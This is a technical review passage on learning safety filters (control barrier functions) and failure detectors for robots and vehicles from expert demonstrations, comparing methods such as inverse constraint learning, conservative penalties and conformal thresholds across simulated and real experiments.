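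The filter in step 2 can take two forms. In the full version, Yang and Sibai fit a new barrier function in every round. In a faster version, they search a grid of possible actions using $\hat c$ directly and fit a barrier function only once, at the end. On the simplest of their four test systems, the full version took 2.7 times as long to train as the faster one.

Step 5 uses the unfiltered controller because by the last round the filtered one rarely enters an unsafe state and would supply few unsafe examples. Yang and Sibai also tried labelling all the states stored during the earlier rounds. On the same simple system, the resulting filter collided in 2.2% of runs, while the filter built from the unfiltered controller's states had no collisions. They suspect that the stored states differ from those the system reaches when the finished filter is running.

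### What a perfect version recovers

A barrier function has to exclude both crashes and the states from which a crash is inevitable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, the classifier's unsafe labels include these states even though the classifier receives no information about momentum.

The argument compares two experts. One avoids only the failure set, such as the trees in a forest. The other avoids the backward reachable set, which contains every state from which hitting a tree is inevitable. Both have the same best policies. An expert who avoids only the trees can never enter an inevitable-failure state, because the run would then end in a tree. An expert who avoids all the inevitable-failure states also avoids the trees, since the trees are among those states. The two therefore produce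 identical demonstrations, and no learner can tell from the demonstrations alone which expert it is watching.

The main theorem concerns what the classifier does with this ambiguity. It assumes an expert who maximises reward plus *entropy*, a measure of randomness, and who therefore takes every action that leaves failure avoidable with some probability, however small. The learner's first policy maximises the same quantity with no constraint. The classifier $c$ then maximises

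$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(c(s^+) - c(s^-)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $s^+$ is a state from the learner and $s^-$ one from the expert. Apart from an added constant, the best $c$ at each state is the logarithm of the ratio between the learner's and the expert's visiting frequencies. A state that the learner visits ten times as often scores about 2.3. A state that the learner sometimes visits and the expert never does scores infinity. Since the expert avoids the backward reachable set and nothing else, the states that score infinity are exactly that set. One round is enough.

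This is useful for anyone who wants a barrier function. The car 0.6 m to the right of centre and sliding right at 1.5 m/s is still in its lane but cannot stay there, and it is correctly labelled unsafe without anyone computing its stopping distance.

The recovered set also depends on the vehicle the expert drove. At the lane centre, the car can recover from slides of up to 2.3 m/s, but a loaded van with half the car's sideways acceleration can recover only from slides of up to 1.6 m/s. The car's learned constraint would therefore wrongly label a 2 m/s slide as safe for the van. Qadri and colleagues warn against transferring learned constraints between systems with different dynamics.

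The theorem's ideal expert is far from a real one. The theorem separates states the expert rarely visits from states it never visits, which finite recordings can't do. If the careful driver is in some safe part of the state space once in every million recorded states, an hour's log of 36,000 states has a 96% chance of containing no visit there. In that log, the region looks exactly like the backward reachable set. A developer with a real log has to use a finite threshold, and where the ratio crosses it depends on how the expert and the controller behave in safe states.

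### An expert with other reasons

The expert may act differently from the controller for any reason, not only because the controller's behaviour is unsafe. Suppose a driver keeps about 0.3 m right of the lane's centre to stay away from lorries, while the reference controller aims for the centre, and both positions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. At a position $y$ metres right of centre, the ratio of the controller's density to the driver's is $e^{4.5 - 30y}$. A classifier with a threshold of 0.6 marks a position as unsafe when this ratio exceeds 1.5, which happens everywhere to the left of 0.14 m, including the middle of an empty lane. Further rounds push the controller to the right until it drives the way the driver does.

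The method of Chou and colleagues has the same problem, since a run down the centre would have a lower cost than the driver's if the developer's cost function leaves out lorries. For a related reason, they don't treat constraints as penalties. If a constraint is only a cost that the expert prefers to avoid, it is unclear whether the expert made a given movement to avoid that cost or to do the task better.

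Demonstrations of several tasks help distinguish some habits from safety constraints. If a driver keeps right only before a particular exit, trips to other destinations show the driver using the centre of the lane, but a driver who keeps right on every trip gives no such evidence. Qadri and colleagues cite a result by Hugessen and colleagues that, with a single task, inverse constraint learning reduces to learning a reward function for some classes of constraint. In those cases, a ban and a dislike are mathematically the same.

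The opposite error is to leave an unsafe state unlabelled because the controller never reaches it. For example, if there is a ditch beyond the hard shoulder and the reference controller always aims for the lane, neither the controller nor the driver ever enters the ditch. The ditch therefore gets no label, and the network's value there is arbitrary. This matters only if a gust or a different reference controller takes the car toward the ditch.

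Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, assign each state-action pair a value that combines expected reward with an estimate of the state's safety, rather than classifying the pair as forbidden or permitted. They then look for a policy that balances caution against high-reward runs that may include unsafe steps. This can suit a learner that is allowed a few mistakes, but a safety filter needs a clear classification because it has to decide at each instant whether to intervene.

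### Four simulated systems

Yang and Sibai compared their labels with three alternatives: the unlikely-action rule of Castañeda and colleagues; the rule of Lindemann and colleagues, which relabels recorded states with few reverse neighbours; and the true labels, which a developer in the field wouldn't have. For each set of labels, they trained a neural barrier function, put it in a filter around a reference controller, and counted collisions and successful arrivals.

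The simplest system is a point robot that can move in any direction and must cross a square with a round obstacle in the middle. Yang and Sibai placed starts and goals on opposite sides so that the direct route runs close to the obstacle's centre. The second system is an inverted pendulum, which must reach the upright position without leaving a permitted range of angles and speeds. The third is a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed, can only steer, and must get past a square obstacle. In the hardest task, a planar quadrotor with six state variables starts 2 units above the ground, tilted by about 72 degrees and drifting sideways. It must right itself and fly to a goal without touching the ground.

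The table gives the percentage of collisions, then the percentage of successes.

| System | Inverse constraint learning | Reverse-neighbour rule | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Dubins car | 1.8 / 97.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 75.0 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

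The unlikely-action rule led to collisions in 2.8% of the pendulum runs and successes in 97.2%. On the quadrotor, it led to collisions in 65.7% of runs and successes in 2.8%. Yang and Sibai also describe its collision rate on the Dubins car as high, and on the point robot it failed to recover the shape of the obstacle.

With the reverse-neighbour rule, the point robot never hit anything, but it reached its goal in fewer than one run in ten because the learned function was negative in part of the region the expert had driven through. Even with the true labels, the robot failed to reach its goal in 14% of runs. The filter almost stops a robot in front of a round obstacle if it heads straight for the middle, so some of the failures probably come from the filter and not from the labels.

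The pendulum is an easy test because its reference controller already pushes it back towards upright. With no filter, it would leave the permitted range from only about 9% of starting states, if these are spread evenly over that range. The reverse-neighbour rule lowers this failure rate to 5.0%, removing about half of the failures, and the unlikely-action rule lowers it to 2.8%, removing about two thirds. Inverse constraint learning and the true labels remove nearly all of them.

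The quadrotor shows the clearest differences between the methods. Training on the true labels kept collisions to 1.5%, so the network, the optimizer and the filter all worked well enough, and most of the additional collisions under the other methods came from the labels. The faster version of inverse constraint learning had about eleven times as many collisions as the true labels, which is too many for a machine that has to stay in the air, but about a quarter as many as either rival. The full version, which fits a barrier function in every round, cut collisions to 9.3% and raised successes to 87.6%, but took a quarter more training time. The faster version replaces the filter with a grid of actions, a crude substitute when the system has six state variables and needs precise control.

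Yang and Sibai already have a classifier that scores every state, but on the quadrotor their barrier function did better than two controllers that use the classifier directly to search a grid of actions. The first controller collided in 32.1% of runs. The second searched a grid with nine times as many actions and collided in 24.2%, but choosing an action took about seven times as long as solving the filter's quadratic program.

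### Which labels were wrong

To find out why the competing methods did badly, Yang and Sibai plotted the labels that each method gave to the pendulum's states. The points that the unlikely-action rule labeled unsafe overlapped with the expert's safe ones, as tends to happen when the data are dense. But the rule did far worse on the six-variable quadrotor, where such overlap should be rarer, so overlap can't fully explain its poor results. Yang and Sibai did not inspect the quadrotor's labels in the same way.

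The reverse-neighbour rule avoided the overlap but detected a false edge near the pendulum's upright position, the goal of every run, and marked states there as unsafe. This is likely because a run counts as finished when it comes within 0.1 of the goal, so the recordings contain fewer states inside that circle, and rare states get low counts. A filter that is negative around the goal will keep the system from reaching it.

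The labels from inverse constraint learning came closest to the true ones. The classifier marked most of the failure states as unsafe, and also states that were still within the permitted range but would lead out of it, as the theorem of Qadri and colleagues predicts for the ideal case. For the point robot, it drew the boundary around the obstacle correctly but also marked the outer parts of the plane as unsafe, because the expert's runs were concentrated around the obstacle and rarely reached those parts.

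### Choosing the threshold

The threshold $\delta$ determines which states the controller may visit while the classifier is learning, and later which states count as unsafe when the barrier function is fitted. An error in one round therefore affects the data for the next. If $\delta$ is too low, the filter blocks the controller from states that the expert uses. If it is too high, the controller keeps driving through the obstacle and the barrier function is fitted to wrong labels.

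Yang and Sibai tried a range of values on the point robot and the Dubins car and found that a poor choice could ruin the result. A value of 0.6 worked well throughout their experiments. They recommend trying values between 0 and 1 and keeping the one that does best on validation data.

That advice is easy to follow in a simulator that counts collisions. But a developer who wants to prevent tailgating can validate only against more safe driving, which can never reveal that the threshold is too high. The value 0.6 may not carry over either, because it refers to how much more often the controller visits a state than the expert does, and a different controller would change that ratio.

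### An expert built from the same controller

The comparison favours inverse constraint learning in a way the percentages don't show. For the point robot, Yang and Sibai produced the expert's runs by adding a correct barrier function to the reference controller, and the learner started from the same reference controller. The expert acted differently only because of the obstacle, so every difference between the expert and the learner was evidence about safety, as the method assumes.

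The demonstrations on the other three systems also came from controllers built on barrier functions, one written by hand and the others trained as neural networks. The point robot is the only system for which Yang and Sibai name the same reference controller as the expert's starting point. But none of the demonstrations came from a human driver, and no expert had a habit of keeping right or leaving a generous gap. A barrier-function filter intervenes as little as it can, so it leaves hardly any unnecessary clearance.

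The competing methods never ran the reference controller while generating their labels, so they had no information about which states it would reach. Inverse constraint learning trained its barrier function on states that this controller reaches, and was then tested with the same controller. A developer with a good simulator and a fixed controller would have the same advantage, but someone who wants one filter to work with many controllers would not. The experiments did not test a filter with a controller other than the one used to train it.

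A fairer test would record people driving with their own habits, give the learner a controller without those habits, and count how much harmless driving the filter then blocks. The closest example is the experiment by Chou and colleagues with human drivers in a simulator, but even there the developers specified the cost function they assumed the drivers were minimising.

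## Out-of-distribution scores and the learner's own states as unsafe examples (2025 and 2026)

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 don't need the reference controller that inverse constraint learning requires. Some use an *out-of-distribution score*, a number that is high for states unlike the training data. Others use the states a robot visits while learning to imitate the expert. All of them need something beyond a log of careful driving, such as a few recorded crashes or a simulator in which the robot can crash.

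### Labels that spread back from a crash

Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, start with a mixture of safe runs and runs that end in a collision. They label the states of the safe runs safe and each collision state unsafe. They leave the nine recorded states before each collision (1.8 seconds in their simulations) unlabeled at first, because nobody knows at which of them the crash became unavoidable.

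The program labels these states during training. For each unlabelled state $o$, a second network called the actor proposes the action that should raise the barrier function most, and a model of the dynamics gives the state $x'$ that follows. The program labels $o$ safe if

$$h(x') > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad x' \text{ is in-distribution},$$

and unsafe otherwise. One action per state is enough, because if the best one fails the test, the others fail too. Take the car 0.6 m to the right of centre and sliding right at 1.5 m/s. After 0.2 s of full steering to the left, it is at 0.84 m and still sliding at 0.91 m/s. It needs 0.14 m to stop the slide and has 0.06 m, so a correct $h$ is negative there and the earlier state becomes unsafe. At 1.2 m/s, the same manoeuvre leaves the car with 0.12 m when it needs 0.06 m, and the earlier state becomes safe.

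The labels depend on the function that they help to train, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. The in-distribution test is meant to limit this by rejecting next states on which $h$ is unreliable. It uses two other scores, which a separate network learns from the same safe and unsafe points. A state passes if the first score exceeds 0.1 and the second exceeds 0.9, so both a lenient and a strict classifier must classify it as safe. The test is therefore good at rejecting ambiguous states, where the two classifiers disagree. It's less clear that it rejects unfamiliar ones, because the training doesn't determine either score far from the data, and both could be high there. The program also assigns no labels during the first tenth of training.

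The earlier methods compute the rate term on recorded actions. If several drivers of varying skill pass through the same state, the usual loss therefore requires $h$ to meet the rate condition under every action they took, including the worst. Yu and colleagues instead compute the term on the actor's proposed action, which is closer to the definition of a barrier function.

Their loss also allows a trivial solution similar to the constant one. It has no margins, so a function that is zero everywhere satisfies every term, even with unsafe labels. To prevent this, they divide $h$ by its average over a sample of safe states during training. Any nonzero constant then becomes 1, which gives a loss of 1 at every unsafe state.

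For the hardware test, a person drove a wheeled robot among pedestrians for 40 minutes, deliberately failing for about 25 of them. These failures were low-risk because the robot's top speed was 0.22 m/s. In 30 test runs, the learned function succeeded 28 times, compared with 14 for a standard neural barrier function trained on the same recordings. Two conventional navigation programs succeeded 24 and 26 times, and a hand-tuned controller that steers away from nearby obstacles succeeded 24 times. The learned function's advantage over the standard barrier function is convincing, but its two-run lead over the better navigation program could be due to chance. Its remaining failures happened when pedestrians moved in ways that the recordings did not cover.

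The recorded failures are the extra information here. Without them, setting the barrier function and both scores to a high constant would fit the data, and the program would never label anything unsafe.

### Pushing down the value of unfamiliar states

Tabbara and Sibai also train on labelled safe and unsafe runs, but they deal with unfamiliar states without labelling them. From each recorded safe state $x$, the computer draws several random actions $v$ and uses a learned model to predict the state $x'_v$ that each would lead to. The loss then includes the term

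$$\frac{w_c}{N}\sum_{x \text{ safe}} \tau \ln \sum_{v} \exp\!\big(h(x'_v)/\tau\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of safe states and the inner sum also includes the state that actually came next. The expression $\tau \ln \sum \exp(\cdot/\tau)$ is a smooth version of the maximum, and it approaches the true maximum as $\tau$ shrinks. Minimising it pushes down the values of all the reachable states, and the highest ones most. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for training controllers on recorded data that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the recordings.

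In places that the demonstrator visited often, the safe term pushes $h$ back up, and the balance between the two sets the size of the learned set. Let $p$ be the density of recorded safe states and $m$ the density of the predicted ones. If $\tau$ is large compared with the differences in $h$, the penalty weighs all the predicted states about equally. Leaving out the other terms, the loss near a given state is

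$$w_{\text{safe}}\,p\,[\gamma_{\text{safe}} - h]_+ + w_c\,m\,h .$$

Below the margin, raising $h$ reduces this loss only if $w_{\text{safe}}\,p > w_c\,m$. The learned set therefore contains the states where $p/m$ exceeds $w_c/w_{\text{safe}}$. Steinwart and colleagues found the same kind of set for a classifier trained on artificial outliers, but here the outliers lie one step away from the data.

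Suppose the careful driver's sideways speeds at the lane centre follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.17 m/s, and each random action lasts 0.1 s. Random steering changes the speed by up to 0.29 m/s either way, so the predicted speeds are more spread out than the recorded ones. With $w_c = 0.5$ and $w_{\text{safe}} = 1$, the learned set ends at about 0.33 m/s and leaves out 5% of the driver's own speeds. With $w_c = 1$, it ends at about 0.20 m/s and leaves out a quarter of them. The car can recover from 2.3 m/s at the centre, so both sets are far too small.

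The penalty also counteracts the constant solution. It gives a high constant a higher loss than a low one, and a function that decreases away from the data a lower loss than either. The penalty could therefore work on safe demonstrations alone if the model predicts unfamiliar actions well enough, but Tabbara and Sibai did not test it that way.

They compared barrier functions trained with the penalty, without it, and with the unlikely-action labels of Castañeda and colleagues. In a navigation task with a top-down view, they paired each filter with a controller cloned from all the data, one cloned from only the safe runs, and one that simply heads for the goal. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that had a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal, and a run can count toward both.

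| Controller | No filter | Without penalty | With penalty | Unlikely-action labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned from all runs | 36 / 98 | 6 / 68 | 0 / 86 | 14 / 96 |
| Cloned from safe runs | 22 / 92 | 16 / 78 | 0 / 94 | 10 / 98 |
| Heads for the goal | not reported | 20 / 34 | 4 / 58 | 80 / 94 |

The penalty reduced collisions and let more runs reach the goal than the same training without it. The more cautious loss may have been less obstructive because a function that is wrong in unfamiliar places also blocks harmless movements there. In a simpler version of the task, where the controller knew its exact position, the penalty made no difference. The filters trained with and without it both avoided every collision, and about 93% of runs reached the goal, compared with only 6% with the unlikely-action labels.

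Tabbara and Sibai also tested simulated swimming and hopping robots with a speed limit. Averaged over five controllers, the swimmer broke the limit for about 30 time steps per run without a filter, 12 with the filter with the penalty, 47 with the filter without the penalty, and 102 with unlikely-action labels. For the hopper, the figures were 15 without a filter, 6 with the penalty, 8 with the filter but no penalty, and 45 with unlikely-action labels. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the unlikely-action rule, whose designers intended it for data without labelled failures.

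Another test compared the penalty with its harshest alternative, which labels every state reached by a random action as unsafe. For the swimmer, this raised violations to more than 130 time steps per run. These labels conflict with nearby safe labels, whereas the penalty can lower a value slightly without forcing it below zero.

The weight $w_c$ is hard to choose. Tabbara and Sibai trained three barrier functions for the hopper, and the best settings for each had weights of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.5. They picked these settings by counting violations in the simulator, which a developer with only safe driving data cannot do.

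### Alarms fitted to successful runs

Robots that imitate demonstrations also need to detect their own failures. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, treat this as a one-class problem, the kind Schölkopf and colleagues addressed with the one-class support vector machine. Xu and colleagues fit a score to successful demonstrations and raise an alarm when the score gets too high. The alarm is weaker than a safety filter because it does not correct the robot's action, but it needs no model of the dynamics.

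Xu and colleagues compared several scores, and the most reliable came from a network that learns to turn observations into random noise. In training, the network receives a mixture of an observation $O$ and noise $Z$ and predicts the difference $Z - O$. At run time, a single step from the observation gives an estimate of the noise, $Z_O = O + f(O, 0)$, and the score is $\|Z_O\|^2$. They expect $Z_O$ to resemble ordinary noise when the observation is familiar. But if training pairs each observation with independent noise, the best prediction from the observation alone is $-O$, because the noise averages to zero. A well-trained network then gives a $Z_O$ near zero on familiar observations, and the score measures its error on unfamiliar ones.

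### The 95th smallest score

A score needs a threshold, and Xu and colleagues set it by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past scores into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. In its simplest form, the developer records $n$ further successful runs and notes the highest score in each. For an error level $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

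$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

With 99 runs and an error level of 5%, $k$ is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the 99 only if it takes one of the top five places, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%, whatever the score measures and however the scores are distributed.

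Using each run's highest score matters because the alarm can go off at any moment. If a detector made 50 independent decisions per run, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would raise at least one false alarm in 92% of successful runs.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. If the score were a random number drawn once per run, the threshold would still produce false alarms in exactly 5% of successful runs, but the detector would miss 95% of the failures. A very good score has the same false alarm rate, so the calibration data can't be used to distinguish it from a random one. Lowering the threshold catches more failures, but measuring how many requires tests on actual failures.

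The 5% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 runs, the detector's long-run false-alarm rate has a 2.5% chance of being above 10%. With 19 runs, $k$ is 19, so the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the chance rises to 13.5%. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task at the 5% level, the smallest number for which the rule gives a threshold. That study also recorded ten failed runs for each type of failure to measure detection.

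### A threshold for each moment

A single threshold suits a short, uniform task, but a robot folding a towel may normally produce high scores at one stage and low ones at another. Xu and colleagues therefore set a threshold that varies over time. They use one group of calibration runs to calculate the average score at each moment. For each run in a second group, they find the largest amount by which the score exceeds that average. They then use the conformal rule to turn these amounts into a width, which they add to the average. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would measure how far a score falls below the average.) The width can also vary over time.

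An older score measures whether a robot's successive plans agree with each other. In a task where the robot places a square nut on a peg, this score raised its alarm after an average of 352 time steps with a fixed threshold and 119 with a varying one. A successful run took 151 steps on average. Switching to the varying threshold improved accuracy in five of eight settings and reduced it in the other three.

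Across the simulated tasks, the best score in each setting had an average *balanced accuracy* of about 76%, which is the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. On real robots that folded towels and wiped up spills, it was about 74%. If the false alarm rate had been exactly 5%, a detector with a balanced accuracy of 76% would have caught 57% of the failures. The figures are a little higher than a developer could expect in advance, because the best score in each setting was picked after the test.

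The guarantee weakened on the real robots, where successful runs were scarce. Xu and colleagues set the width from 12 to 23 runs. With 12, the conformal rule requires the 13th smallest score, which doesn't exist. Even a threshold at the highest of the 12 scores only limits false alarms to 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

Changed conditions caused bigger problems. When the towel started out crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or had a new colour, thresholds calibrated under the original conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. The ranking argument no longer applied, because the new runs did not come from the same source as the calibration runs. Xu and colleagues recalibrated on successful runs from the new conditions. This helped, but it meant collecting such runs for every change. They also note that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps ought to count as failures.

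The detector also requires a label for each of the robot's runs, marking it as a success or failure. The calibration runs come from the robot's own attempts, not the expert's, so someone has to let the robot attempt the task and discard the failures. In the simulated assembly task, the robot succeeded 77% of the time and the calibration used 747 successful runs. Collecting that many takes about 970 attempts, of which more than 200 fail. The method doesn't use these failures for fitting, but the developer still observes them.

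*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, to anomaly detection. After a one-class score and a conformal threshold flag an anomaly, the model assesses whether it threatens the task and filters out harmless changes to the scene. Because this step can only remove alarms, the limit on false alarms still holds, but the number of missed failures cannot fall and may rise. The step helps distinguish dangerous states from unusual ones, but it depends on how accurately the model assesses threats to the task.

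### The imitator's own states

The other source of contrast is the learning robot's own behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* recovers a reward function from demonstrations and trains a policy on it. In its adversarial form, a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's.

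Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, had already combined this procedure with a barrier function, but their unsafe examples came from a program that picked 1,024 states within a set distance of an obstacle, not from the learner. The method was meant to let a person supply "potentially dangerous" states, which the robot must pass through before it reaches a dangerous one, so that nobody has to crash. The learner's states entered only the rate term, which pushed the policy to respect a barrier function that had already been trained. In a simulated race with eight moving obstacles, the collision rate fell from 0.58 to 0.49, and for a drone among 32 obstacles it fell from 0.61 to 0.31, though with large variation between runs. The method still relied on someone knowing where the obstacles were and how close was too close.

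*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, from July 2026, makes the barrier function itself the discriminator. It scores a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by

$$D_h(s, s') = h(s') - h(s) + \alpha(h(s)),$$

which is the rate condition for a system that moves in steps. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, a move from 0.4 to 0.3 scores +0.1 and a move from 0.1 to −0.1 scores −0.15. Training raises the average score of the expert's moves and lowers that of the learner's, while a penalty keeps the function from becoming too steep. A further term makes $h$ positive on the expert's states and negative on the learner's. The learner then improves its policy against the new $h$, and the cycle repeats. The expert's recordings need only states, because the score contains no actions.

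Treating every state the learner visits as unsafe is reasonable early in training, when the learner hits walls and strays far from the expert's paths. But as it imitates the expert better, more of these labels are wrong. If the learner visits every state exactly as often as the expert, the two averages of $D_h$ are equal for any $h$, and each state is pushed up as much as down. The data then no longer determine the sign of $h$ anywhere. Even before that, the labels reflect only how often the learner and the expert visit each state. If the learner circles near the goal twice as often as the expert, training pushes $h$ down there, although the area is safe.

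The method avoids this collapse by keeping old data. In the version that plans ahead, a buffer holds 200,000 of the learner's past moves, and the discriminator trains on samples from it. Suppose 80% of the buffer is good imitation and 20% is early crashes. Training then pushes $h$ down at the expert's states only 0.8 times as strongly as it pushes $h$ up, so $h$ stays positive there, while at the crash states it only pushes $h$ down. If newer moves replaced all the early crashes, the two pushes at the expert's states would balance again. The barrier function therefore depends on the learner's early failures, and a learner that drove well from the start would supply few useful unsafe labels. In the method of Yang and Sibai, by contrast, the reference controller keeps trying to take the direct route, so its states remain informative for longer.

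### A wall that was not there in training

The main simulation test used a small car in a maze. Horizontal walls changed position during training, and for the test the developers placed a vertical wall in the middle. They added the barrier function to three existing imitation methods. GAIL and AIRL train a policy network, while MPAIL plans by simulating moves ahead. The developers also tested GAIL and MPAIL on a real one-tenth-scale car, using demonstrations that an expert had driven in an empty room. Each version had 20 trials across four new arrangements of obstacles.

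| Method | Collisions with the new wall, simulation | Collisions, real car | Goal reached, real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier function | 0% | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 12.3% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier function | 0% | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| AIRL | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| AIRL with barrier function | 0% | not tested | not tested |

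The barrier function eliminated collisions in every setting where they had occurred without it. It also helped the planner reach the goal on the real car, but it lowered the planner's reward in simulation from 0.46 to 0.34. AIRL had fewer violations and higher reward during training without the barrier function. Zero collisions in 20 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The policy network with the barrier function hardly ever reached the goal, so its lack of collisions is weak evidence that it drives safely.

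The new wall was less unfamiliar to the discriminator than the test suggests, because one of the discriminator's three inputs shows whether an obstacle occupies the map cell directly under the car. The other two are the car's position coordinates. During training the learner hits walls in many places, so occupied cells appear almost only among the learner's states. The discriminator can therefore learn that an occupied cell is unsafe wherever it is, and this rule carries over to a wall in any position. The result is useful and shows that the labels taught the right rule, but the map supplies the definition of an obstacle, and on the real car a motion-capture system supplied the exact obstacle positions.

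The map would not help in this way with hazards it does not mark, such as tailgating. The developer would have to include the gap to the car ahead in the state, and the learner would have to follow too closely in simulation often enough to generate contrasting examples. The boundary would then lie at the gaps the expert kept, including any extra distance the expert left out of habit. The method's developers acknowledge that it can become too cautious when the expert shows only a few of the valid strategies.

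The inputs also leave out speed and heading, so $h$ gives the same value to a car moving slowly past a wall and one driving straight at it. This is tolerable for a slow model car that can stop almost at once and whose planner looks several steps ahead. But the motorway car 0.6 m from the lane centre is safe at 1.2 m/s and cannot recover at 1.5 m/s, so no function of position alone can separate those two states.
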